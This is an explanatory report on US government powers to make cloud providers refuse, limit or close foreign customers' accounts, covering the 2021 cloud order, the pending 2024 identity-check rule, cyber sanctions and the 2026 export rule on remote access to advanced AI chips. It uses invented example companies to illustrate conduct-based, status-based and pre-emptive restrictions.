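# Government powers to cut off foreign cloud customers, and the gap for restricting AI training in advance

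## How governments can reach a cloud account

Cloud computing is the renting of computers over the internet. A company that needs a thousand processors for a month can rent them from another country and leave the building, electricity and repairs to the cloud provider. This creates a security problem for governments. A hacker can rent servers for an attack, and a firm that cannot lawfully buy certain American chips can pay to use them remotely. A government can respond by ordering the cloud company to refuse the customer, restrict what the customer may use, or close the account.

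The United States has written two powers of this kind. One covers foreign customers and jurisdictions with ties to malicious cyber activity. The other, in force since 19 November 2026, covers large amounts of computing power that foreign data centres sell to companies from arms-embargoed countries. Neither clearly covers a foreign customer that is headquartered elsewhere and has broken no rule, even if officials are worried about its next artificial intelligence (AI) model.

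### Providers, accounts, resellers and end users

The industry calls this kind of renting infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024) describes it as remote access to servers, storage, networking and virtualisation (software that splits one physical machine into several that behave as separate computers). The White House's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), which is Executive Order 13984 ("the 2021 order"), gives a legal definition. The important part is that the customer can run software "that is not predefined". An IaaS customer picks the operating system and the applications, whereas the provider of web-based email chooses the program. The IaaS provider keeps the hardware running, so it knows how many machines a customer has and who pays for them, but it may know little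 about what the machines are computing.

The 2021 order defines an account as a "formal business relationship" for supplying these products, with a record of the transactions. A reseller holds an account to rent the capacity to others. The end user is the party whose software runs on the machines, and there can be several companies between the end user and the provider. Suppose a data-centre company in Virginia rents 500 processors to a reseller in Dubai, which rents 200 of them to a software house in Jakarta, which uses them on behalf of a client in a fourth country. The Virginia company has one account, in the reseller's name.

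The White House said it acted in 2021 partly because foreign resellers make it easier for hostile actors to get American cloud products and evade detection. Another stated reason was that hackers move to replacement servers and destroy the evidence before officials can obtain information through legal process.

The 2021 order defines a "United States provider" as any US person that offers an IaaS product, and US persons include the foreign branches of American companies. A Malaysian company with its own data centre in Johor would ordinarily fall outside that definition, even if all its chips were American designs. A government that wants to reach that company's customers needs another way to do so, most obviously through the chips.

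A provider can do four things to an account:

- It can refuse to open one.
- It can limit one, for instance by capping the number of processors or excluding the most powerful chips.
- It can suspend one, which stops the machines but usually leaves the customer's stored data in place for a while.
- It can close one for good.

Providers already refuse, close and limit accounts for commercial reasons, such as unpaid bills or a breach of the terms of service. Under the 2021 order, the Secretary of Commerce may "prohibit or impose conditions on" opening or maintaining an account, which means the Secretary can require a provider to take any of these three steps.

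The effect of a cut-off depends a good deal on its timing. If every provider refuses a customer from the outset, it cannot start its job in the cloud. A customer that loses its account three weeks into a job loses the machines but keeps anything it has already copied elsewhere. In AI work, that can include a partly trained model, which the customer can continue training with another provider.

### Why large training runs need data centres

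An AI language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input into an output. A training run sets these parameters. The computer takes a piece of text, predicts what comes next, measures the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, which are fragments of text about the size of a short word.

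The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. One such operation is a FLOP. For a standard language model, a common rule of thumb is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the total in FLOP, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. For concreteness, take a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text. That comes to $6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{13}$, or $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. A data-centre chip that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second would need about 475 years. Ten thousand of those chips, if they worked together without loss, would finish in about 17 days.

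Large training runs usually happen in data centres because a run on ten thousand chips needs a great deal of power and cooling, and very fast links so the chips can keep exchanging results. A developer can own the data centre or rent space in somebody else's. Training a small model takes far fewer chips, and so does fine-tuning, which is the further training of an existing model. A few rented machines may be enough for either, and an account of that size looks like thousands of others.

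Renting AI chips through the cloud also weakens a ban on buying them. American export rules barred Chinese-headquartered firms from buying top-end AI chips, but in the mid-2020s those firms seemed free to rent them in third countries, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips over the same period, though some of those chips were probably smuggled onward, so the import figures are an imperfect measure of renting. American officials call the practice "remote access", which the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre without receiving any hardware, software or technology.

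### Three grounds for a cut-off

A government could order a provider to cut off a customer because of what the customer did, where it is headquartered, or what it might do. Three hypothetical customers illustrate the differences.

Delmar Hosting rents American servers and sublets them by the week. Investigators trace three ransomware campaigns (attacks that lock a victim's files until the victim pays) to servers that Delmar supplied, and Delmar ignored the complaints each time. An order against Delmar is a conduct-based restriction. It relies on evidence of past events: logs, payments and unanswered emails.

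Northgate Translation is a Singapore company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in Shanghai. It wants to use 2,000 advanced chips in a Malaysian data centre to train a translation model, and nobody has accused it of wrongdoing. A limit on Northgate would be a status-based restriction, because officials would base it on who owns the company and how much computing power it wants, regardless of its record.

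Ardósia Labs is a Portuguese-owned start-up in Lisbon that pays its bills and has never attacked anyone. It is renting 8,000 chips to train a model that finds software flaws, which would be useful both to people who defend networks and to people who break into them. Stopping Ardósia would be a pre-emptive training restriction, based on a forecast about a model that does not exist yet and what unknown people will do with it.

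Real instruments don't fit this distinction exactly. The 2021 order also permits measures against a whole jurisdiction if enough people there supply or obtain American cloud products for malicious use, so a blameless customer there could lose its account because of its neighbours' conduct. The 2026 remote access rule responds to a worry about the future, as with Ardósia. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, justifies the rule by what advanced models could do, such as helping to develop weapons or coordinate cyber-espionage. But the rule's test is the location of a headquarters, so officials don't have to forecast what any particular customer's model will do.

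### The legal tools

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President regulate or prohibit many transactions in which foreigners have an interest, once he has declared a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The cloud powers rest on an emergency declared on 1 April 2015 over malicious cyber activity. It lapses unless the President renews it each year, and a White House notice extended it beyond 1 April 2024. President Biden also relied on this emergency for his 2023 AI order, which he reported to Congress as a further step in the same emergency (White House, *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate*, 2023).

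Blocking sanctions are one use of IEEPA. When the Treasury Department lists a person, Americans must freeze any of that person's property they hold and stop dealing with them. A cloud provider must therefore end service to a listed customer, along with all other business. The 2015 order allowed these sanctions against hackers, and the White House's *Taking Additional Steps with Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2025) reported an update to the criteria for listing them. The law firm Wiley's *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud Software and Remote Computing Services* compared the 2021 order's planned lists of persons and jurisdictions to Treasury's. The comparison is only partly apt, because the 2021 order's "special measures" (its name for these bans and conditions) apply only to cloud accounts and can stop short of a ban.

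Export controls apply to goods. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the Commerce Department require licences for dual-use items, meaning civilian goods that also have military uses, and BIS writes the detailed Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under it. The regulations still apply after an item leaves the United States, covering its re-export from one foreign country to another and its transfer within a country, so a licence requirement can bind the Malaysian data centre that the 2021 order does not reach. However, WilmerHale quotes older BIS advice that supplying computational capacity, as a cloud provider does, "would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider ships nothing to the user. The 2026 rule departs from that advice, and WilmerHale doubts that ECRA clearly supports all of the rule.

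### Identifying, reporting and cutting off

Governments can place three quite different duties on a provider. Ardósia, the Lisbon start-up, is again a useful test.

A duty to identify requires the provider to check who Ardósia is and keep a record, much as banks do in know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Ardósia can use the chips once it has filled in the forms. The records in the 2021 order include the customer's name, address, national identification number, means of payment, email address and telephone number, and the internet addresses from which it uses the account.

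A provider with a duty to report must also tell the government that a foreign customer is buying enough computing power for a large training run. The government then knows about Ardósia, but reporting does not stop the run.

The provider has to refuse or stop the service only under a duty to cut off. A reporting duty only gives officials information, but it is easy to mistake for a power to halt training because both concern the same customers and can appear in the same document. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal, has three objectives, according to an article in the National Law Review: customer identification, a power to prohibit or restrict access, and reports of foreign persons' training of large AI models. The reports would have told officials about Ardósia.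 The power to restrict access came from the 2021 order, which concerns malicious cyber activity, and Ardósia has not engaged in any.

The duties can also depend on one another. The 2021 order bars the Secretary from imposing any special measure, including a cut-off, until 180 days after the final identification rules come out.

The 2026 rule instead puts a licence requirement on the chips and leaves chip sellers and data centres to find out whose computing they are supplying. The rule took effect on 19 November, with public comments open until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A data centre that cannot get a licence has to keep the customer's computing power below the threshold or turn the customer away. For the customer, this has much the same effect as an order to limit or close its account.

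The table lists the main instruments. Only the 2023 AI order and the 2024 proposal have a trigger based on what a customer's model might later do, and both require only reports in that case, not a cut-off.

| Date | Instrument | What it did | Duty and ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2015 | Cyber sanctions order (Executive Order 13694) | Declared the cyber emergency and let Treasury block hackers' property | Cut off, for conduct |
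| 19 January 2021 | The 2021 order (Executive Order 13984) | Told Commerce to propose identity checks and special measures for cloud accounts | Identify foreign customers; cut off, for conduct |
| 30 October 2023 | AI order (Executive Order 14110) | Told Commerce to propose reports on foreign customers' large training runs | Report, for possible future use |
| 29 January 2024 | The 2024 proposed cloud rule | Combined the 2021 order's duties and the training reports in one draft | Identify; report, for possible future use; cut off, for conduct |
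| 20 January 2025 | Revocation of the AI order | Withdrew the 2023 AI order and left the 2021 order standing | Removed the presidential order behind the training reports |
| 19 November 2026 | The 2026 remote access rule | Required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply large computing power to companies from Macau or Country Group D:5 (the arms-embargoed countries, including China) | Cut off without a licence, for status |

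On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), a White House order directing agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, the new term covers the same technologies as the statutory definition of AI, and agencies need not rewrite older regulations. The "advanced SI models" in the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2026 rule are therefore advanced AI models, and the phrase does not imply that they outperform people.

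## The case for cutting off only customers tied to malicious cyber activity

A government could limit its cut-off power to customers it has found doing something wrong. The argument for this limit is that a company that keeps its website, payroll and order book on rented servers can stop working within an hour of losing them. Cutting off a named customer therefore works as a penalty, whatever officials call it, and a penalty normally follows a finding about what somebody did.

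A second investigator can check the server logs of Delmar Hosting, the reseller whose servers turned up in three ransomware campaigns. Delmar can dispute what the logs appear to show, perhaps by showing that a thief had taken over one of its accounts. It could also have avoided trouble by acting on the complaints. But Ardósia Labs, the Lisbon start-up with the flaw-finding model, can't use logs to prove that strangers won't misuse its model two years from now, and there is no rule it could follow to avoid being cut off.

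Foreign customers also have less reason to leave US cloud companies if they expect to keep their servers as long as they attack nobody. Commerce asked for early comments on the 2021 order in September 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the proposed cloud rule with its preamble, reports that some commenters warned that the threat of cut-offs alone could drive foreign customers to cloud companies headquartered elsewhere.

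The government needs evidence about a customer even if it cuts that customer off as a precaution, which is how the White House's 2021 order can be read, given its language of protection and deterrence. The customer's record is the easiest evidence to check. A more serious objection to the limit is that somebody has to be attacked first. That may be tolerable for ransomware, because the attacks come in series and stopping the fourth is worth a lot even after three have succeeded. It would be much harder to accept if the first misuse were a catastrophe, so supporters of the limit have to think such cases are unlikely or leave them to another government power.

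### What the Secretary must find about a person

The 2021 order comes close to this view. Its section 2, published in the Federal Register as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), told the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations rather than closing any accounts itself. Under those regulations, the Secretary could order American providers to act after making a finding about a foreign person or a foreign jurisdiction.

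The finding about a person requires a "pattern of conduct". The person must have made a practice of obtaining American cloud products for malicious use, or of offering products that others use maliciously. The order does not define "pattern", though a single attack would presumably not be enough.

The wording is stricter on resellers than on direct customers. A direct customer meets the test only if it obtains servers "for use in" attacks, which suggests that its purpose matters. A reseller meets it if the products it offers "are used for" attacks, so Delmar might qualify even if it didn't know what its tenants were doing. This is uncomfortable if a cut-off is a penalty, because the text treats a reseller that is at fault for ignoring complaints the same as a blameless one that a tenant deceived.

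Malicious cyber-enabled activity is defined fairly narrowly. It covers activity without authority under US law that seeks to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computers, networks or the information on them. Ransomware qualifies because it makes files unavailable. A fraudulent online shop that doesn't break into any computers or networks probably doesn't qualify, and neither does training an AI model, even if someone later misuses the model.

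The Secretary needs "reasonable grounds" for the conclusion, a phrase the order also does not define. In ordinary legal use, it means facts that would lead a sensible person to the conclusion, which is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Before making a finding, the Secretary must consult the Secretaries of State, the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary does not need their agreement.

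Section 2 also lists factors the Secretary must consider. For a person, these include how far that person uses American cloud products for attacks, and how far others do so with products the person supplies. Two further factors protect resellers. The Secretary must consider how much legitimate business in the jurisdiction runs on their products, and whether something milder than a special measure would be enough. As worded, neither factor covers a direct customer, because both refer to a person who offers products. The Secretary may consider anything else that seems relevant, so could ask the same questions about a direct customer, but does not have to.

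After a finding, the Secretary must choose a measure, weighing the cost and competitive damage to American providers, the harm to legitimate business, and the effect on national security, foreign policy and law enforcement investigations. Investigations are included because police sometimes want a hacker's servers left running so that they can watch them.

The measure against a person bans or sets conditions on any account "in the United States" that involves that person. The 2024 draft drops "in the United States", which would seem to extend the measure to accounts that American companies run on servers abroad.

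### How a whole jurisdiction can lose its accounts

The finding about a jurisdiction is the least like a penalty for conduct, because it lets the Secretary ban or restrict accounts held by any foreign person located there, whether or not that person has done anything wrong. To make the finding, the Secretary must have reasonable grounds to conclude that the jurisdiction has "any significant number" of foreign persons who offer American cloud products that others use for attacks, or who obtain such products directly for attacks.

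Neither the order nor the 2024 draft defines "significant number". Suppose American cloud companies have 50,000 customers in country A, 100 of them attackers, and 400 customers in country B, 40 of them attackers. Attackers are then 0.2% of customers in country A and 10% in country B. Country A is the stronger candidate for a cut-off if the test is a count, but country B is if the test is a share. A ban on country A would also cut off 49,900 innocent customers. The wording permits either reading and sets no minimum for either.

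The required factors narrow this only a little. The Secretary must consider evidence that attackers got American cloud products from sellers in the jurisdiction, including through reseller accounts, and how far the jurisdiction is a source of attacks. The Secretary must also consider whether it has a mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States (an agreement to help with each other's criminal investigations) and how much help American officials have actually received. Customers have no control over their government's treaties. The factors for this finding do not include legitimate business, which the Secretary considers only when choosing a measure.

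The drafting is also inconsistent. The Secretary can make the finding because of a jurisdiction's sellers or its direct buyers, but the clause that authorises the measure refers only to a jurisdiction with a significant number of persons *offering* the products. Read literally, it authorises no measure when the finding rests entirely on direct buyers. The same clause ends by mentioning accounts that American providers maintain "for or on behalf of a foreign person", without repeating the reference to the jurisdiction. Taken alone, those words would cover every foreign customer. A sensible reading confines them to the jurisdiction in the finding, but the 2024 draft copies both oddities almost word for word.

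The argument for a jurisdiction-wide power is speed. If a country's authorities won't help and its resellers don't vet their customers, attackers can switch resellers faster than the US government can investigate each one. Someone who thinks only customers tied to malicious cyber activity should be cut off could accept part of this argument, because the Secretary can impose conditions instead of a ban. Customers in that country might then face stricter identity checks but keep their servers. A blanket ban is much harder to reconcile with that view, since it would also cut off customers with no such ties.

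### The 2024 draft and its unfinished status

The order gave Commerce 180 days, until July 2021, to propose regulations. Commerce asked for preliminary comments that September, received 21, and published its draft on 29 January 2024, about three years after the order. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies, listed the draft as proposed but not finalised, based on a copy from 18 March 2025. No later notice finalising or withdrawing the draft has surfaced, so it was probably still pending in December 2026.

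The legal basis for the special measures is still in place. A notice of 24 March 2026 in the Federal Register (2026) continued the cyber emergency and named the 2021 order among the steps taken under it. The notice also recorded the revocation of the 2023 AI order. That revocation affects more than the draft rule's reports on AI training, because Commerce had also relied on the AI order when it proposed that American providers make their foreign resellers check identities. Commerce would now have to argue that the 2021 order supports that duty, and it might succeed because that order mentions verifying a "sub-lessee".

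It is very unlikely that Commerce has imposed any special measure. The order requires a 180-day wait after the final identity rules, so a measure could be in force by the end of 2026 only if those rules were issued by early July. The draft also didn't propose a first target. *Proposed rulemaking by US Department of Commerce introduces new obligations*, from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, noted that the draft suggested no specific jurisdictions.

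Section 7.307 of the draft sets out how a cut-off would work. Commerce could open an investigation itself or act on a referral from another agency or a cloud provider. The Bureau of Industry and Security said Commerce would use information it already held, along with public and other sources. The Secretary would then issue an unclassified written determination that summarised the evaluation, stated which finding the evidence supported and explained how the measure fitted the 2021 order. Within ten days the Secretary would have to notify one committee in each house of Congress. Section 7.307 does not require Commerce to warn the customer or hear its answer before deciding.

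The draft is inconsistent about when a provider must act. Under section 7.307, the Secretary imposes the measure when issuing the determination, but providers don't have to carry it out until 180 days later. In the preamble, the determination takes effect 30 days after publication in the Federal Register. The 180-day clause looks like a mistake. The 2021 order includes a one-off wait of the same length, and the drafters may have attached it to the wrong event. A final rule would have to resolve the conflict, because six months' warning gives a hacker plenty of time to move.

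A determination would lapse after 365 days unless the Secretary found that the measure was still necessary and published an extension. If the 180-day delay applied, a ban would bind providers for only about the last six months of its first term.

Penalties would fall mainly on providers. Section 7.309 allows a civil penalty of up to $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is greater. A provider that kept serving a banned customer who paid $3,000 a month would face the fixed maximum, while one that kept serving a banned reseller with a $20 million contract could owe $40 million. Wilful violations could bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Before paying a civil penalty, the provider would get a written explanation and 30 days to petition against it. Section 7.307 gives no equivalent right to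 the customer who loses the account.

### Why a cut-off needs identity checks

A ban on a named customer does little if the customer can come back under another name. Commenters told Commerce that providers collected no uniform set of data from new customers but usually asked for an email address and a payment method. A banned customer can quickly replace both and sign up again.

Section 7.302 of the draft would require each US provider to run a written Customer Identification Program. The provider would first check whether the customer and its beneficial owners were all US persons. If they were, most of the duties would not apply. For all other customers, the provider would have to collect the details listed in the 2021 order, except the national identification number, which Commerce dropped because it thought verifying the number would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary. The provider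 would then have to verify the customer's identity, through documents or other means, well enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was.

Checking a customer's beneficial owners is the main way to catch a banned customer who returns. A beneficial owner is an individual who substantially controls the customer or owns at least 25% of it. If a banned hacker sets up a new company, the provider may recognize the owner's name even though the company's is unfamiliar. But five partners with 20% each would all fall below the ownership threshold, and the provider would have to notice which of them had substantial control.

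Providers would keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account, so that investigators could trace an attack after the attacker had left. Some commenters doubted the whole approach, arguing that malicious actors are savvy enough to evade identity checks. They are probably right about the most capable groups, who can use stolen documents or a paid front man. The checks would still hinder less capable actors and help the government identify people to whom it could apply a special measure.

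The draft has a separate and much faster cut-off for resellers. Under section 7.303, an American provider must take steps to close a foreign reseller's account once it has evidence that the reseller is not running proper identity checks or is making no good-faith effort to prevent attacks. If the provider knows that the reseller has not fixed the problem, it must end the relationship within 30 days. The Secretary does not have to make a finding first. Delmar, which left complaints unanswered, would probably lose its account this way long before the government finished consulting.

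Two exceptions leave gaps. The Secretary could exempt a provider from the identity checks after finding that its own programme for deterring abuse followed good security practice. The provider would still be subject to special measures, but might have less complete records to search when one was imposed. The draft also does not count a foreign subsidiary of an American cloud company as an American provider, so a banned customer might try the subsidiary, unless the subsidiary was reselling its parent's capacity and so came under the reseller rules.

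### From a ransomware report to a closed account

Suppose the draft had become final as published, and more than 180 days had passed. Halden Data is an invented foreign company that rents servers directly from a provider in Virginia.

On 3 March a hospital in Ohio finds its files locked. Investigators trace the attack to two of Halden's servers and ask the provider for its records, which show Halden's name, owner and payment card, and the internet addresses used to control the servers. The provider can close the account that day under its terms of service, without any new rule. Halden then opens accounts with two other American companies, and by the end of May investigators have tied it to attacks on a school district and a shipping firm.

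Halden's conduct now looks like a pattern. On 1 June one of the three providers refers Halden to Commerce. Over the summer officials compare the logs and payments from all three, check that the same owner is behind each account, and consult the other departments. The Justice Department might ask for a delay if its agents are watching Halden's servers. The Secretary then has to choose between a ban and conditions. A ban is likely because there have been three attacks and there is no sign of honest business.

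The Secretary issues and publishes the determination on 1 September. It takes effect on 1 October under the preamble's timetable, but under the text of section 7.307 no provider has to comply until 28 February, almost a year after the attack on the hospital. Each American provider then searches its customer records for Halden and its owner, closes any account it finds and refuses to open new ones. The ban expires at the end of August unless the Secretary extends it.

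By that point Halden has probably moved. A procedure this long doesn't solve the problem of replacement servers, which helped prompt the 2021 order. But the determination would bind all providers in the United States at once, while the first provider's decision in March applied only to its own services. The Bureau estimated that there are about 25 core providers, with up to 1,837 firms affected if every telecommunications reseller is included. This wider reach is more useful against a reseller with an established business and a reputation than against a hacker who treats servers as disposable.

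### Two existing models, banks and blocked property

Commenters had urged Commerce to borrow from the sanctions procedures of the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), and the Bureau confirmed that it had looked at them. But much of the order's wording follows section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. That law lets the Treasury Secretary impose "special measures" if there are reasonable grounds to conclude that a foreign jurisdiction or bank is "of primary money laundering concern". Both list factors such as legal assistance treaties, legitimate business use and the competitive position of American firms, often in nearly the same words. One heading in the 2024 draft refers to jurisdictions and persons "of primary malicious cyber-enabled activity concern".

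Section 311 works through correspondent accounts. A foreign bank that wants to make dollar payments usually keeps an account at an American bank and routes its customers' payments through it. If the American bank closes that account, all of those customers lose the route. The model suits cloud resellers fairly well, because their tenants reach American servers through the reseller's account. It fits somebody like Halden less well, because Section 311 targets the bank that gives the launderer access, while the 2021 order extends the same mechanism to the attacker.

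The order omits some of the limits in the banking law. Four of section 311's five measures only require American banks to keep records or collect information, such as who owns an account. The fifth, a ban or conditions on correspondent accounts, can be imposed only by regulation, which ordinarily means publishing a proposal and taking comments. The 2024 draft would let the Secretary ban a cloud customer by a written determination, without first publishing a proposal.

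Blocking sanctions under the 2015 cyber order are blunter and faster. Treasury can list a person whose cyber activity contributes to a significant threat to the security, foreign policy or economy of the United States, or anyone who materially assists that person. An American provider must end service as soon as the person is listed. It cannot refund a prepaid balance, because the money is now blocked property, and it must report the block to OFAC within ten business days. The same duties apply to any company in which listed persons together own 50% or more, even if the company itself is not listed. A provider that serves such a company by mistake can still face a civil penalty.

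| | Section 311 | The 2021 order's special measures | Cyber blocking sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Treasury Secretary | Commerce Secretary | Treasury Secretary |
| Possible targets | Jurisdictions, banks, types of account or transaction | Jurisdictions and persons | Listed persons and companies they own |
| What a full ban stops | Correspondent accounts at American banks | Accounts with American cloud providers | Nearly all dealings with Americans |
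| How a full ban starts | By regulation | By written determination, with the delay unsettled | On listing |
| Milder options | Record-keeping, information duties, conditions on accounts | Conditions on accounts | Licences for particular dealings |

The government can already cut off a serious attacker for its conduct without the 2024 rule. Treasury could list Halden and its owner, and every American provider would have to drop them at once. It could also list Delmar if Delmar's services materially helped the attackers. The special measures would mainly let the government act in cases below the "significant threat" threshold, impose conditions short of a ban, and target whole jurisdictions. The last of these powers fits least well with the principle of punishing only conduct.

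## The case for denying computing power by country of headquarters

A power that depends on malicious activity would not cover Northgate Translation, because the Singapore company with the Shanghai parent has never attacked anyone. If Northgate tried to buy the 2,000 chips it wants to use in Malaysia, the seller would need an American export licence, and BIS could refuse one without any evidence against Northgate. Supporters of a headquarters-based limit want similar rules to apply when Northgate rents the chips. In the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, says "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either."

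### Why renting might deserve the same treatment as buying

Governments withhold AI chips to deny buyers what the chips can produce. When Northgate finishes training a model, it has a file of parameters that is the same whether the chips were in Shanghai or Johor, and it can copy that file home that day. If companies can rent chips abroad without restriction, a ban on sales mostly changes which country the data centre is in.

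Chinese companies seem to rent large amounts of computing power. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and three co-signatories cited a Barron's report that the Chinese company Tencent had secured 15,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese cloud provider. Tencent could not buy those chips, but the signatories accepted that renting them broke no export rule. The think tank IAPS estimated in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that renting could raise China's access to advanced AI computing power by about 60% in 2026. The estimate relies on press reports of rented capacity equal to 670,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which are hard to check, but even half that capacity would leave a large gap in a ban on sales.

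With a headquarters test, officials also don't have to prove what Northgate intends. The ARI letter bases this argument on military-civil fusion, China's policy of moving civilian technology into military use. It cites a review of Chinese military AI contracts in which close to three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies without state ownership ties. If so, officials can't find the military's suppliers by looking only at defence firms.

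However, the statistic doesn't show that most Chinese AI companies supply the military. Three-quarters of the suppliers could be civilian even if only one civilian company in a hundred supplied it. Supporters of the limit need to argue instead that officials can't tell in advance which companies will end up helping the military. Northgate may intend to translate novels, but the Chinese government could still demand the model later. Northgate, its provider and BIS can at least all check where its parent is headquartered before anyone signs a contract.

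Renting chips gives a Chinese company less than buying them, because a provider can cut off a renter, whereas an owner keeps its chips even if US policy changes. This difference matters a lot for a company that needs chips every day to run a service, but much less for a training run, because the customer keeps the finished model after the account closes.

The claim that Chinese customers can't buy advanced chips has also become less accurate. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales of certain chips to China and Macau. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) cap those shipments at 50% of the product's volume for American use and require an independent laboratory to test the chips. The buyer must also screen its own customers to keep prohibited parties from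 using the chips remotely. Treating rentals like sales would then mean licensing the rental of those chips, and perhaps not banning it.

The view has support in both parties. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, endorsed the Remote Access Security Act. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, leads the bill in the House with Jasmine Crockett, a Texas Democrat. Its Senate sponsors and cosponsors include Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network co-signed the ARI letter.

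The Trump administration adopted the same policy in the 2026 remote access rule. BIS issued the rule, but its announcement credited the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). WilmerHale took this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

### Earlier limits on chips for Chinese companies

A headquarters test has applied to chip sales since 17 November 2023. Section 744.23(a)(3) of the export regulations requires a licence to send advanced chips anywhere "for an entity" that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (31 May 2026) confirmed that this includes subsidiaries, such as Northgate, in other countries. Section 744.23(a)(3) does not mention a Malaysian company that buys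 chips for itself and rents them to Northgate.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025, would have set a worldwide licence requirement for the chips, sorted countries into tiers, and let approved data-centre operators build abroad with fewer licences. It would also have controlled certain model weights, the parameters of a trained model. A company outside the arms-embargoed countries could have received chips totalling up to 26,900,000 TPP, or about 1,700 advanced processors, each year without a licence. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the 2026 rule formally rescinded it.

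BIS also issued guidance in May 2025 on computing power used to train AI models for companies from China and the other D:5 countries. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes that access to this computing power could require a licence under the "catch-all" controls, which apply to otherwise unrestricted transactions when the supplier knows of a forbidden use, in this case weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Under related guidance, exporters were to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts.

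A supplier that believed Northgate was training a translation model faced little risk under that test. Under the 2026 rule, the supplier may need a licence even if its belief is correct.

### What the 2026 rule covers

The main provision is a new section 744.24. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, D:5 or Macau companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries in Group D:5, among them Haiti and the Central African Republic. In practice China matters most, since few companies in the other countries are likely to rent at this scale.

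The covered hardware is mostly data-centre AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 and B200, and the servers that contain them. Related software and technology are also covered, but separate high-bandwidth memory chips are not. BIS kept an older rule that extends American controls to advanced chips made abroad with American technology, and the controls still apply when those chips are inside a foreign-made server. A foreign product with only a small share of controlled American parts is ordinarily not subject to the regulations, but Morrison Foerster notes that nobody can rely on that allowance after learning of a prohibited use.

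TPP measures a chip's theoretical peak speed:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times R \times b$$

$R$ is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second, in trillions, and $b$ is the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The formula multiplies by two because each step contains two operations. An H100 can do about 989.5 trillion steps per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832.

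Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so 757 H100s are below the threshold and 758 are above it. For the B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, the result is 333.3, so the 334th chip crosses the line. The National Law Review made the same conversion for other hardware:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
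| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 racks |

If Northgate's 2,000 chips are H100s, they come to about 31.7 million TPP, more than two and a half times the threshold. Tencent's 15,000 Blackwell chips would come to 540 million TPP if they were all B200s.

The threshold limits how fast a customer can compute, but not its total computation. Ten thousand chips could finish the earlier example, a training run of $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, in about 17 days. Northgate could do the same run on 757 of these chips without a licence under section 744.24, but it would take about 229 days. A run a hundred times larger would take more than 60 years on the same 757 chips.

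The threshold applies to the total number of chips across "linked data centres", meaning sites with physical or digital connections that let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. An operator therefore can't avoid it by putting 500 chips in each of two buildings and running them together.

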